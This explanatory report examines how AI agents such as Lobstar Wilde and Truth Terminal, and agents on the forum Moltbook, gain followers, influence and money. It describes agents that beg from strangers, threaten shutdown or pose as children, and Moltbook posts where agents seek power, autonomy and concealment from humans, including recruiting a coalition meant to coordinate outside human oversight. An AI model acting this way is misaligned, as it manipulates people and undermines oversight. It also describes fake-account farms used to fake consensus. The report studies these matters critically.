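# Reputation, audience and trust as a source of power for AI agents

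## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold reputation as a source of power?

An AI agent is a language model with tools and instructions that let it act over many steps, often with stored memory. Agents now run social media accounts, trade, write software and advise customers, and a few have gained followers and a name that strangers recognise. A good reputation is a resource for people and firms because it can bring in customers, credit, votes and invitations, and economists and sociologists have long studied how this happens. An AI agent's reputation is unusual because the agent's character, its underlying model and the person who runs it can each change while the name stays the same.

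Lobstar Wilde, an agent that appeared on the social network X in February 2026, is a small case with a good public record. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it on OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. He told the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under his online name, pashpashpash. He gave the agent $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana, an X account and the means to trade. Thousands of people followed the account within hours. Strangers then launched an unsolicited cryptocurrency in the agent's name, put five per cent of the supply in its wallet and arranged for the wallet to receive a fee from every trade.

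The agent got into the habit of sending a few hundred dollars' worth of this token to people who begged it for money, with a mocking public comment. After a crash wiped its conversation history, it mistook its entire holding for a small purchase it had just made and sent all of it, about 52 million tokens, to a man who had asked for roughly $320. The holding was worth $441,000, according to *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The mistake drew attention, which led to trading, and the trading fees refilled the wallet. Pash reports that by the end of the day the account had 17,000 followers and the wallet held more than $300,000.

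It is hard to say what Lobstar Wilde owned. Pash had funded the wallet and could stop or restart the agent when he liked. The account could stay up only as long as X allowed it, and Pash knew how little a platform might tolerate. A friend of his had set up OpenClaw the weekend before, and LinkedIn banned the friend the next day. The followers, whose interest kept the fees coming, could leave at any time.

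### Reputation, trust, credibility and audience

Reputation, trust, audience and credibility are different things, though everyday speech blurs them. Reputation is what many people or systems believe about an agent from its public record. Trust is one party's willingness to rely on the agent when that could go badly. An audience is the people an agent can reach repeatedly because they chose to follow or use it. Credibility is narrower than any of these and means that listeners are ready to believe a statement because of its source. "Reputational capital" is a convenient term for reputation, audience and trust as a single stock that can bring later benefits, but an agent can have one of these without the others.

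Lobstar Wilde's mistake enlarged its audience but is unlikely to have made anyone more willing to let the agent look after their money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand tasks to one another, notes that people can quickly withdraw trust from an automated system after an unexpected error. The same event can therefore enlarge an agent's audience and lower trust in it. A large following is also no evidence that trust in an agent is calibrated, which the paper describes as the trust matching what the agent can really do.

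Trust can exist without an audience. Three bookkeepers may fully trust an agent that pays a small firm's invoices, even if the public has never heard of it. A coding agent may have an excellent public reputation and still get no access to a hospital's records. Other agents have contact with the public but neither trust nor a reputation. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that ask strangers for $20, warn that they will shut down without it, and sometimes pose as children. The recipients never chose to hear from these agents, and any success the pleas have comes from pity rather than from the agents' track record.

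In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested how credibility affects persuasion, though with human sources. They gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics and attributed identical texts to different sources. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to the Soviet newspaper Pravda in others. Among the 61 students who attended all three sessions, opinion moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned about as many facts either way, so the source's name seems to have affected what they accepted rather than what they learned.

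The effect was uneven. On the future of cinemas, the distrusted source did slightly better, and over the following month the students' scepticism faded as they stopped connecting the claims with their sources. One distrusted source, a mass-circulation picture magazine that only 5.9% of the students rated trustworthy, is a clear example of a source with a large audience but little credibility.

### Reputation as a power resource

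A power resource helps its holder get other people to do what they would not otherwise do. In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven define one party's power over another as the most it could influence the other, even if it never uses all of that ability. They define influence as power in use. Seventeen thousand followers therefore give an agent potential influence, which becomes actual when somebody buys a token, changes an opinion or runs an errand because of the agent.

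The political scientist David Baldwin argues in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that nobody can tell whether something is a power resource without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. Political scientists call the people being influenced the domain of power and the actions its scope. Lobstar Wilde's domain seems to have been people on X interested in cryptocurrency or AI, and its scope was mainly watching, joking and trading. A follower count doesn't show whether the same people would change a vote or hand over a password.

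### How one resource becomes another

Convertibility is how easily and quickly a holder can exchange one resource for another, and how much is lost in the exchange. Social theorists have explained it in three different ways, and they disagree about how closely reputation resembles money.

In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu defines capital as accumulated labour. It can be economic (money and property), cultural (knowledge, taste and qualifications) or social (the resources a person can draw on through a lasting network of people who know and recognise them). Each form can be converted into the others, but only through work. Someone who wants favours from a network must first give it time and attention, apparently for its own sake, well before needing anything. This delay turns what would otherwise be a plain debt into gratitude. It also creates the main risk,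 which is that the other side can refuse to recognise the debt because there is no contract. Bourdieu adds that the better an exchange hides its economic side, the greater the risk of loss.

Lobstar Wilde started with money, as Bourdieu would expect, because Pash put in $50,000 before anyone followed the account. But it gained its following in hours, whereas Bourdieu describes years of visits and gifts. One explanation is that following someone on X is a much weaker tie than the ones he had in mind. Another is that software has made the work easy, since an agent can answer strangers all night with little effort. If people value attention partly because it takes the giver effort, though, an agent's attention may earn less gratitude per hour than a person's.

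In *On the Concept of Influence*, the sociologist Talcott Parsons (1963) treats influence as a medium that circulates much as money does. People accept a banknote, which has no use in itself, because they expect others to accept it in turn. Similarly, listeners accept a statement they have not checked because of who makes it. Parsons distinguishes influence from three other ways of getting results: offering people an advantage (money), holding them to an obligation under threat of a penalty (power, in his restricted sense), and making refusal feel wrong (an appeal to commitments). Influence gives people reasons to think that the action would be good for them anyway, and those reasons are more persuasive when they come from someone with a reputation for competence and good judgement.

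Influence, like money, runs down with use. Parsons gives the example of the boy who cried wolf, who called for help so often that nobody came when he needed it. Influence can also grow through lending, as bank credit does, when people put their names and reputations behind an association. A respected engineer who vouches for an unknown AI agent lends it influence in the same way. Solidarity backs influence as gold once backed banknotes, because people most readily take the word of someone they regard as one of their own. It is far from clear that an AI agent can rely on such solidarity.

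Critics rejected the comparison of power with money early on. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that power is a hierarchical human relation, not an instrument as money is. Baldwin (1971), in *Money and Power*, argued that money is a measure of value as well as a means of exchange. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. Politics has no common unit, so political exchange resembles barter. Baldwin did allow that a reputation for honesty can sometimes serve a buyer almost as well as cash, as when a shopkeeper extends credit because of it.

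His later article extends this to power resources in general. Baldwin thinks a reputation for credible threats or promises ranks fairly high among them for range of use, along with time and information, but that no political resource is nearly as widely usable as money. He compares analysts who expect a resource to work everywhere to people puzzled by the loser who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Some assets become liabilities in the wrong setting. In his example, threatening voters with nuclear attack guarantees defeat in a New Haven mayoral election. Similarly, a reputation for reckless generosity helped Lobstar Wilde draw a crowd but would count heavily against it if it sought to manage a pension fund.

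Baldwin's is the safest working assumption for AI agents because it requires evidence for each conversion. Following Bourdieu and Parsons, an observer should then look for the work and delay involved, the chance of default, and the wearing-out of influence through use. Together they suggest four questions about any case: how much does the holder obtain, how long does it take, what does the exchange use up, and whose consent does it need?

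The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens shows why amount and time should be considered together. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he sold them all within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. He got only about nine cents per dollar of nominal value, probably because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. When trading picked up afterwards, the same number of tokens had a quoted value of almost $550,000, but anyone selling them all at once could have had the same problem. Reports of an agent's wealth that multiply its tokens by the latest price are therefore likely to overstate how much money its fame could bring in.

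The agent's own fee income looks different. The agent earned it over days without using up its following, which grew as the money came in. It lost any reputation it had for being careful with money, though that may not matter much for an entertainer. The arrangement was fragile because it depended on the consent of others. Strangers had to launch the token, traders had to keep trading it, X had to leave the account open and Pash had to leave the agent running, and any of them could have ended the income.

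### The layers to which reputation can attach

With a human professional, the same person normally earns a good reputation, remembers earning it and can use it. An AI agent has several separable layers, and a follower may have any of them in mind.

| Layer | What it is | In Lobstar Wilde's case | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | The recognisable character, with its name and manner | A bookish, aloof lobster who mocks beggars | The operator, or the agent by rewriting its own files |
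| Memory and instructions | Stored notes and standing directions | Text files on disk, including one with the name SOUL.md | The operator, or the agent |
| Model weights | The trained numbers that define a model version | A language model that Pash reached through an outside provider | The developer by releasing a new version, or the operator by choosing another model |
| Account | The profile or wallet through which others deal with the agent | An X account and a Solana wallet | The platform, and whoever holds the passwords and keys |
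| Operator | The person or firm that runs the agent and holds its accounts | Nik Pash | The operator, by selling or handing over control |
| Developer | The company that trains the model | The company behind the chosen model | The operator, by moving to a rival's model |

An agent's name, memory and followers can be separated from its model in practice. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an article from the United Nations University, explains that OpenClaw stores an agent's memory as plain text files on the owner's disk and lets the owner swap the underlying model. Pash could have kept the name, the files and the followers and switched to a different company's model. Nothing in the design would have alerted followers to the change, and whether they would mind is an empirical question.

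The crash accidentally tested what happens when one layer fails, because it destroyed the conversation history but left the identity files. Pash had the agent read its old messages, and within minutes he could not tell it from the version that had crashed. But it had lost the crucial fact that the wallet already held 52 million tokens, and the six-figure gift followed. A reputation is useful to other people because past conduct predicts future conduct, and that holds only while the layer responsible for the conduct stays in place. Here the public could see that the persona was intact but could not see the memory, where the loss was.

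Bourdieu saw a related danger in human groups. When a group appoints a spokesman, it concentrates its social capital in one person, who can then use it against the group. Bourdieu thought this arrangement always carried the potential for embezzlement. He also observed that people cannot instantly hand over their embodied skills and manner, which die with them. Neither limit applies to a persona in a text file, which somebody can copy, sell or edit overnight. People may grow fond of the persona, or trust the developer's brand, while an operator they have never heard of decides what to ask of them through the account.

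An agent can gain standing without pursuing it. SolanaFloor reports that Pash set Lobstar Wilde the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million, but the pashpashpash post has him telling it to be itself and have fun. Either way, strangers launched the token on their own initiative, and the largest burst of attention came from an error. Something similar had happened earlier with Truth Terminal, another AI account on X whose admirers traded a token. An evaluation that looks only for agents that try to gain influence would miss the influence that people give an agent unasked. An operator who didn't plan for the agent to have a following may also decide to use it once it exists.

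## How do AI agents gain followers and standing, and how unequally?

Lobstar Wilde gained its following through jokes and an accident. Other agents gain standing by doing useful work, posting constantly or being praised by someone already famous, and an operator can also buy or fabricate followers. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, is a good place to compare these routes because thousands of agents started there from nothing within days of each other, and researchers could copy the public record. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026).

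Agents on Moltbook post and comment in topic communities, follow one another and cast upvotes or downvotes. Each has a running score called karma. Many run on OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw's scheduler, the "heartbeat", wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist supplied by Moltbook. Owners can also tell their agents to post at any moment, so an account's popularity may be partly due to its owner.

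### What gets an agent noticed

Being useful seems to help agents gain followers and standing. Among the agents that attracted the most commenters, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one that offered to connect agents securely and another, MoltReg, that offered an easier way to use the site. Outside social media, coding agents can build a reputation by contributing to software projects.

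Agents can also gain influence through spectacle. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) mapped who commented on whom in Moltbook's first twelve days. The top agent on one measure of influence was eudaemon_0, a sociable regular that received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. Senator_Tommy, which played a would-be political boss, ranked second. It received comments from 288 agents but commented on posts by only 12.

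The most active agents are often not the ones that attract the most comments or followers. FiverrClawOfficial wrote 2,480 comments in those twelve days but no posts. When Price and colleagues ranked agents by comments written and by comments received, no agent appeared in the top 20 of both lists. In a sample of 3,050 posts, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between an agent's number of posts and its number of followers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

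What an agent posts about may matter more than how often it posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) covers two weeks in spring 2026. In that time, one account posted about every 3.4 minutes, and the most active tenth of posting accounts wrote 78% of all posts. Posts about outside events, such as court rulings and security breaches, drew 27–60% more comments than other posts.

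Attention from famous people helped Moltbook as a whole more than it helped any particular agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity" and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also marvelled at it. Agents whose posts circulated as screenshots probably benefited most. But an investigator found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

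### How unequal the attention is

Price and colleagues used Moltbook's public interface to collect 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts, dating from 28 January to 8 February 2026. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. To calculate it, add up the gaps between every pair of accounts, then divide by the number of accounts multiplied by the total:

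G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n × Σ xᵢ), counting each pair once

The coefficient is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has everything. For example, if ten accounts share 100 upvotes, the coefficient is 0.5 when five of them get 20 each and 0.9 when one gets all 100.

On Moltbook the coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. Two thirds of the agents that posted did so only once, which kept the coefficient for posts down. 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The median account had 9 upvotes and the average was 441. Removing the top 16 accounts lowers the coefficient for upvotes to 0.837, which is still very unequal.

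The figure of 0.992 is probably less exact than it looks. In this data, the most popular post had 886,840 upvotes, and the more than 10,000 accounts that had posted averaged 441 upvotes each, which implies over four million in the first twelve days. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts up to 9 March, but they counted only 3.2 million upvotes in total and no more than 7,858 on any post. Moltbook may have later corrected inflated counts. The Decoder also reports a voting fault that made new votes cancel earlier ones.

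Attention was highly concentrated by either measure. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared communities on Moltbook and Reddit and found that activity was also more concentrated on Moltbook, where a few authors produced a much larger share of the content.

| What the coefficient measures | Source | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written, first 12 days | Price and colleagues | 0.601 |
| Comments written, first 12 days | Price and colleagues | 0.926 |
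| Upvotes received, first 12 days | Price and colleagues | 0.992 |
| Upvotes received per agent, first 40 days | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 0.901 or 0.931 (they give both) |
| Contributions on Moltbook | *Social Simulacra in the Wild* | 0.84 |
| Contributions on Reddit | *Social Simulacra in the Wild* | 0.47 |

### How an early lead grows

Sociologists call the likely mechanism cumulative advantage. A post gets a few early votes, perhaps on merit or because it had little competition at the time. The site displays the votes and moves the post up the list, where more agents see it. Some of them judge it more favourably because others have already approved of it, and their votes move it higher. The author also gains karma and followers, which give its next post a better start.

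Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested parts of this loop on AI agents. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) showed agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and asked which they would read in full. Each agent could see how many earlier agents had picked each paper. Some papers, chosen at random, started with five selections already counted. Agents chose these papers 60% of the time and the others 14% of the time. Because the papers were listed in random order, the difference was due to the displayed counts alone.

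But popularity counts mostly make agents' shared favourites more dominant, without overriding the agents' own preferences. In Chupilkin's main experiment, which had no artificial head starts, agents that could see the counts concentrated 80% of their choices on about 13 papers, compared with 23 for agents that chose independently. The overall ranking of the papers hardly changed (a correlation of 0.95).

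*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the adaptation, AI agents picked four of 48 songs by title, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. Some groups saw running counts with the songs in random order, and others saw a list with the most popular songs first. When the most popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models tested.

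More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human benchmark. But the problem may not disappear as models improve, since Chupilkin's agents ran on a later model and still responded strongly to five arbitrary selections.

The records from Moltbook fit this mechanism but cannot prove it. Price and colleagues divided agents into four equal groups by when they first posted. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent, and the later groups averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. The medians were much closer, at 21 for the earliest group and 1 for the last. The early agents had more days to collect votes and fewer rivals, and they may have had more skilled owners.

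Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best single predictor of whether a post got any response. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response 96% of the time, compared with 54% for all posts. This relationship is probably partly circular, because votes for those same posts add to the author's karma. Longer posts got more comments, but length had almost no relationship with upvotes.

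### Whether power-seeking agents win more followers

Some of the most popular agents on Moltbook talked openly about gaining power. According to PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, power-seeking posts got about 1.5 times as many upvotes as other posts and twice as many comments. The agents that wrote them had twice the karma and 1.6 times the followers of other agents. One agent, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of these posts. It recruited for a "Coalition" that would coordinate without human oversight, and it promised rewards to early adopters.

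PropensityLabs used Google's Gemini model to check the 1,000 most upvoted posts for five kinds of conduct: self-preservation, seeking autonomy, seeking resources, trying to change the site's rules in agents' favour, and concealment from humans. Gemini flagged 93 posts by 65 agents, and 55 of those posts were about changing the rules.

Restricting the sample to top posts is a serious weakness because it leaves out any power-seeking posts that did poorly. The result therefore cannot show that such talk makes a post more likely to succeed. The restriction also makes the group's finding that 0.52% of authors received 64% of all upvotes much less surprising. Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts held 97% of upvotes, so authors drawn from the top posts were always likely to hold a large share.

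Account age could explain some of the gap in followers, since the earliest arrivals did much better. Activity is a less likely explanation because it is only weakly related to followers. PropensityLabs did not report a comparison between agents of similar age or activity.

Another problem with the definition is that "seeking resources" included strategies for accumulating karma, so a post could count as power-seeking because the poster asked for the votes that made it popular. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a post that got 26,729 upvotes. The poster announced that the post would reach number one and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it.

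Some independent evidence suggests that provocation attracts a response. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents over nine days, found that adversarial posts received six times the engagement of normal content. This does not show that agents prefer to follow those that seek power.

It is also unclear whether agents or people were seeking the power. Li uses the timing of posts to argue that people drove the episodes that made Moltbook famous, such as the agents' invention of a religion and their manifestos against humanity. An agent that acts only on its scheduled heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it on impulse makes them uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

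Of six viral episodes, three began with accounts that posted irregularly, one with an account between regular and irregular, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. A shutdown provided some support for this way of classifying accounts. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular posting rhythms, compared with 37% overall.

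Still, Li calls the episodes "overwhelmingly human-driven", which is a stronger claim than three cases out of six can support. Irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found uneven rhythms in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active, but these agents typically acted every few minutes or several times a second, which suggests automated bursts. People probably started some of the famous episodes, and perhaps most of them.

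Li's study did not test the 93 flagged posts, so it doesn't directly refute PropensityLabs' study, but it does change what the posts' popularity could mean. If a person wrote Senator_Tommy's speeches, the upvotes are weak evidence of what agents want for themselves. They may still show what agents approve of, if the voters were agents acting on their own.

### Buying or faking a following

Fake accounts were very easy to make on Moltbook because the site did not limit registrations. Fortune (2026) reports that the security researcher Gal Nagli had an agent register a million of them. Adding followers took little more than running a script. The site claimed about 1.5 million agents in its first days, but an exposed database showed that only about 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of about 88 each. By May Moltbook had just over 200,000 agents with human verification, so checking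 owners seems to make fake accounts considerably harder to create.

An operator can use such accounts to start cumulative advantage. Five selections were enough to do this in Chupilkin's experiment, and an operator with 88 agents could supply many times that number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator's agents can also, more subtly, pose as independent voices and appear to reach a consensus. Comments are also easy to produce in bulk. Li found that four accounts, posting in coordination about 12 seconds apart, wrote 32% of all comments in a sample of more than 400,000.

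A false early lead, such as one that was bought, may last longer among AI agents than among people. In 15 of the 16 human groups that could see download counts in the original Music Lab experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked when they chose alone. Hashemi and colleagues found no consistent correction among AI agents, and when songs were listed by popularity, the average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs while the agents only read lyrics, and the agents might also have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

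### A high count and an audience that acts

Moltbook's numbers are a poor guide to whether an agent's followers will act on what it posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a post with two upvotes and, by the site's own count, 99,463 comments. The heartbeat checklist led agents to comment but never included upvoting, so many comments did not imply approval. The Decoder reports that a faulty ranking system kept some posts at the top for more than 17 days, and agents kept replying to them. About 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

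Most of the audience also went silent. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93% had stopped doing either two days before the end of the 40-day study. A silent agent presumably still counts as a follower.

Karma is no better as a measure of trust. Ting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and considered karma a good indicator of trust among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation (0.001) in a much larger set of profiles. A few unusual accounts may have hidden a relationship among ordinary agents. For example, the agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts.

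*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) tests more directly whether karma reflects trustworthiness. A language model rated the trustworthiness of 5,000 active agents from three comments each. Median karma was 117 among agents with low ratings and 116 among those with high ratings. Three comments are limited evidence for judging an agent, but a strong link between karma and trustworthiness would probably still have been visible.

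Ties that involve more commitment may be less concentrated. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped the trust links among 626 agents on another network, the Pilot Protocol. The uneven distribution of links fits cumulative advantage, but the best-connected agent had 39 links, only about six times the average. Giving an upvote takes almost no effort or risk, but a trust link may expose an agent to harm if the other agent misbehaves, which would be a reason to give fewer of them.

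## How much money can an audience bring?

An AI agent with a public name can make money from it in four main ways. Customers may pay a trusted seller more than an unknown one. Many followers may each give a little, a few rich admirers may give a lot, and speculators may buy an asset because the agent's name is attached to it. The biggest sums come from speculation, but much of that wealth exists only on paper, and many of the buyers lose money.

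### A higher price for a trusted seller

The value of a good name is easiest to measure when one person sells similar goods under two names. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment of this kind. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards on eBay, used his established account and seven new accounts he had opened, which had no ratings. The established account's score, the number of users who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively, was above 2,000. Swanson sorted postcards into matched pairs of lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair the established account would sell. The service and starting prices were the same, and the two lots in each pair went on sale in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the experiment.

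Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The established account also sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new accounts. The premium is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −1% to 19%, and the estimate rose to nearly 20% when the researchers changed how they treated lots that sold at the minimum bid.

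Some of the established account's premium may have come from loyal customers rather than the public score. Counting each bidder once per lot, 24% of bidders on the established account's lots had previously left feedback for Swanson, compared with 11% on the new accounts' lots. Results vary between goods. Of the 15 earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues review, most found that good ratings helped sellers, but three found no effect. One of the larger premiums was $45.76 on golf clubs, a little over 10% of the average price.

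Bad ratings did surprisingly little harm. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each. In 35 further pairs, a small sample, those accounts did about as well as new accounts with clean records. This was probably because eBay's listings then displayed only the overall score, so buyers had to click through to find the complaints. A marketplace for AI agents could therefore change how much a reputation is worth by changing what its listings display.

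The value of this premium to an agent is proportional to its sales, regardless of how many followers it has. At 8%, the premium is worth $80 a year to an agent with annual sales of $1,000 and $80,000 to one with annual sales of $1 million. Swanson was a person selling to people, and an AI seller's premium could be quite different, especially if other AI agents do the buying.

### Small payments from many followers

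An agent that sells nothing can still ask its followers for money. What one appeal raises depends on four numbers:

income = followers × share who see the appeal × share of those who pay × average payment

Suppose an agent asks its 200,000 followers for money, 10% of them see the request, and 0.5% of those pay an average of $20. Then 20,000 people see the request, 100 of them pay, and the agent gets $2,000, or one cent per follower.

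These rates are assumptions, and errors in them multiply. An appeal raises $80 if 2% of followers see it and 0.1% of those pay, but $16,000 if the rates are 20% and 2%. Many followers may never see the appeal, since 93% of regular participants on Moltbook had gone silent by the end of a 40-day study. If silent followers see nothing, an appeal can reach at most 7% of followers and raise no more than $1,400. But those participants were AI agents, and many people read without posting, so the Moltbook figure is a weak substitute for measuring a human audience.

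The share of the audience who pay is the least certain number, and it is unlikely to stay the same from one appeal to the next. If an agent raised $2,000 every week, it would have $104,000 after a year. If the first appeal raised $2,000 and each later one raised 20% less than the one before, the total would never exceed $10,000. If influence runs down with use, as Parsons argued, an agent could therefore raise far less than its first appeal suggests.

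An AI streamer or musician may be able to avoid some of this fatigue by selling subscriptions. If the same 100 people paid $5 a month instead of $20 once, they would bring in $6,000 a year. An AI influencer can also charge sponsors to reach followers who pay nothing themselves. At an assumed $10 per thousand views, a post with 20,000 views would earn $200. These amounts are revenue, not profit, because somebody has to pay for computing and often for people to edit the pictures, songs or video.

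### Asking strangers

A wave of begging emails in 2026 suggests that an agent without a reputation may earn little from an appeal. Tangermann reports that the magazine Futurism received more than a dozen in six weeks from agents on iLands, which describes itself as a "user-generated agent network". Some offered to write articles or check facts, and one scheme let the buyer name any street on Earth. An agent called Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. Its email to one publication had bounced, and it had not pitched to another because of a policy against AI-written submissions.

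Yun described its poverty while asking for money, so the description may not be true. Even if it is, a few failures are weak evidence about how often strangers pay. If 0.5% of strangers paid, an agent that emailed a dozen of them would still have a 94% chance of getting nothing. We would need to see about 600 refusals in a row to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 0.5%.

A very low donation rate could also be enough. If one stranger in 10,000 paid $20, begging would break even at a cost of a fifth of a cent per email. Yun said that every action drained its budget, so its emails were not free, but the cost of running agents is falling quickly. We can't tell from these emails how much a reputation would have added. Finding out would take an experiment like Swanson's, in which a well-known agent and an unknown one send the same plea.

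### Truth Terminal and its patron

Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, received a large gift and then became the subject of financial speculation. In early 2024 its creator, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talking to each other without end. In one conversation they invented a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. Ayrey then trained a version of the open model Llama on his own conversations with Claude. According to a profile published by Mike Solana in *Slop World*, a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Ayrey had provoked Claude into refusing. The resulting bot was crude, attention-seeking and devoted to the religion.

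Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, was among the bot's first few dozen followers on X, and the two were negotiating within a week of its launch there. The bot told him that it needed a new processor, "AI tunings" and financial security, and he offered $50,000 in bitcoin. It replied that it was willing to make money only if it could keep pursuing its core goals, which included fart jokes and poetry.

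That gift equals 25 of the $2,000 appeals in the example above, but the bot had far fewer than 200,000 followers at the time. It gained 8,000 in its first week, had 63,400 in October 2024 according to Daily Dot, and had reached about 250,000 by March 2025. For large gifts, the number of followers an agent has matters less than who they are.

The bot's money and following also helped each other grow. According to The Information, Andreessen's posts drew attention to the bot, and someone then created a cryptocurrency in its honour. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, go further and credit the gift with prompting the bot's ambition to have its own token. The blogger amistrongeryet argues that the bot planned nothing, and that people in an online subculture found it funny and gave it money for fun. These accounts disagree about the bot's intentions, but in all of them people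 supplied the money and made the token.

### The GOAT token

The token was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes how it took off. Swarms of bots on X look for popular jokes and promote coins named after them. They had already promoted a coin for another AI account, Fi, without much success. Truth Terminal had been posting about a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus, and an unknown person launched a coin with that name, GOAT for short. A user on X asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address, and after it posted one, it received about 1.93 million tokens. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, and the price soared.

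GOAT's total market value reached $1.3 billion, but Truth Terminal had received only 1.93 million tokens, about 0.2% of the supply. The table gives the nominal value of those tokens at different prices.

| When | Price of one GOAT | Nominal value of 1.93 million |
|---|---|---|
| First peak, 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $1.0 million |
| Low on 21 October 2024 | $0.21 | $410,000 |
| 25 October 2024 | About $0.70 | $1.35 million |
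| All-time high | $1.35 | $2.6 million |
| August 2026 | About $0.014 | $27,000 |

The final price comes from CoinGecko's market data page, *Goatseus Maximus*. At that price, the tokens that made Truth Terminal famous as the first AI millionaire were worth just over half of what Andreessen had given it.

None of the values in the table was cash, and a large sale can bring in far less than the quoted price, as it did for the man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens. GOAT had many traders, though, and Lazar guessed in October 2024 that the bot could sell its holding for a good part of the quoted value without lowering the price much. A holder still has to sell while conditions are good to get that money.

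Other people also sent coins to the wallet. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* counts more than 300 kinds of token in it, most of them worthless, and compares the wallet to a billboard. Many of the gifts were advertising. Anyone could send a coin, which cost almost nothing to make, and traders who checked the wallet would see the coin's name. In one case, fans found an outline for a coin called SCOOP in the old Claude conversations, created it and sent the bot half the supply, as the outline specified. That holding was worth more than $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

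### What Truth Terminal actually sold

The best evidence of real money comes from Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts. Its market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that Ayrey and the bot's finance committee accepted an anonymous private offer and sold part of the holding on 21 January. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* adds that the buyer had to hold the tokens "responsibly". This condition was meant to protect the seller, because a large sale on the open market would have pushed down the price of the seller's remaining tokens.

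CryptoRank reports that 15 million tokens were sold and another $7.41 million worth remained in the wallet. The source is careless, giving the remainder as 5.1 billion tokens when its dollar figure implies 5.1 million. At the $1.45 price it quotes from two days later, the 15 million tokens were nominally worth about $22 million. Buyers who accept limits on reselling normally expect a discount, so the proceeds were probably lower, though still likely in the millions.

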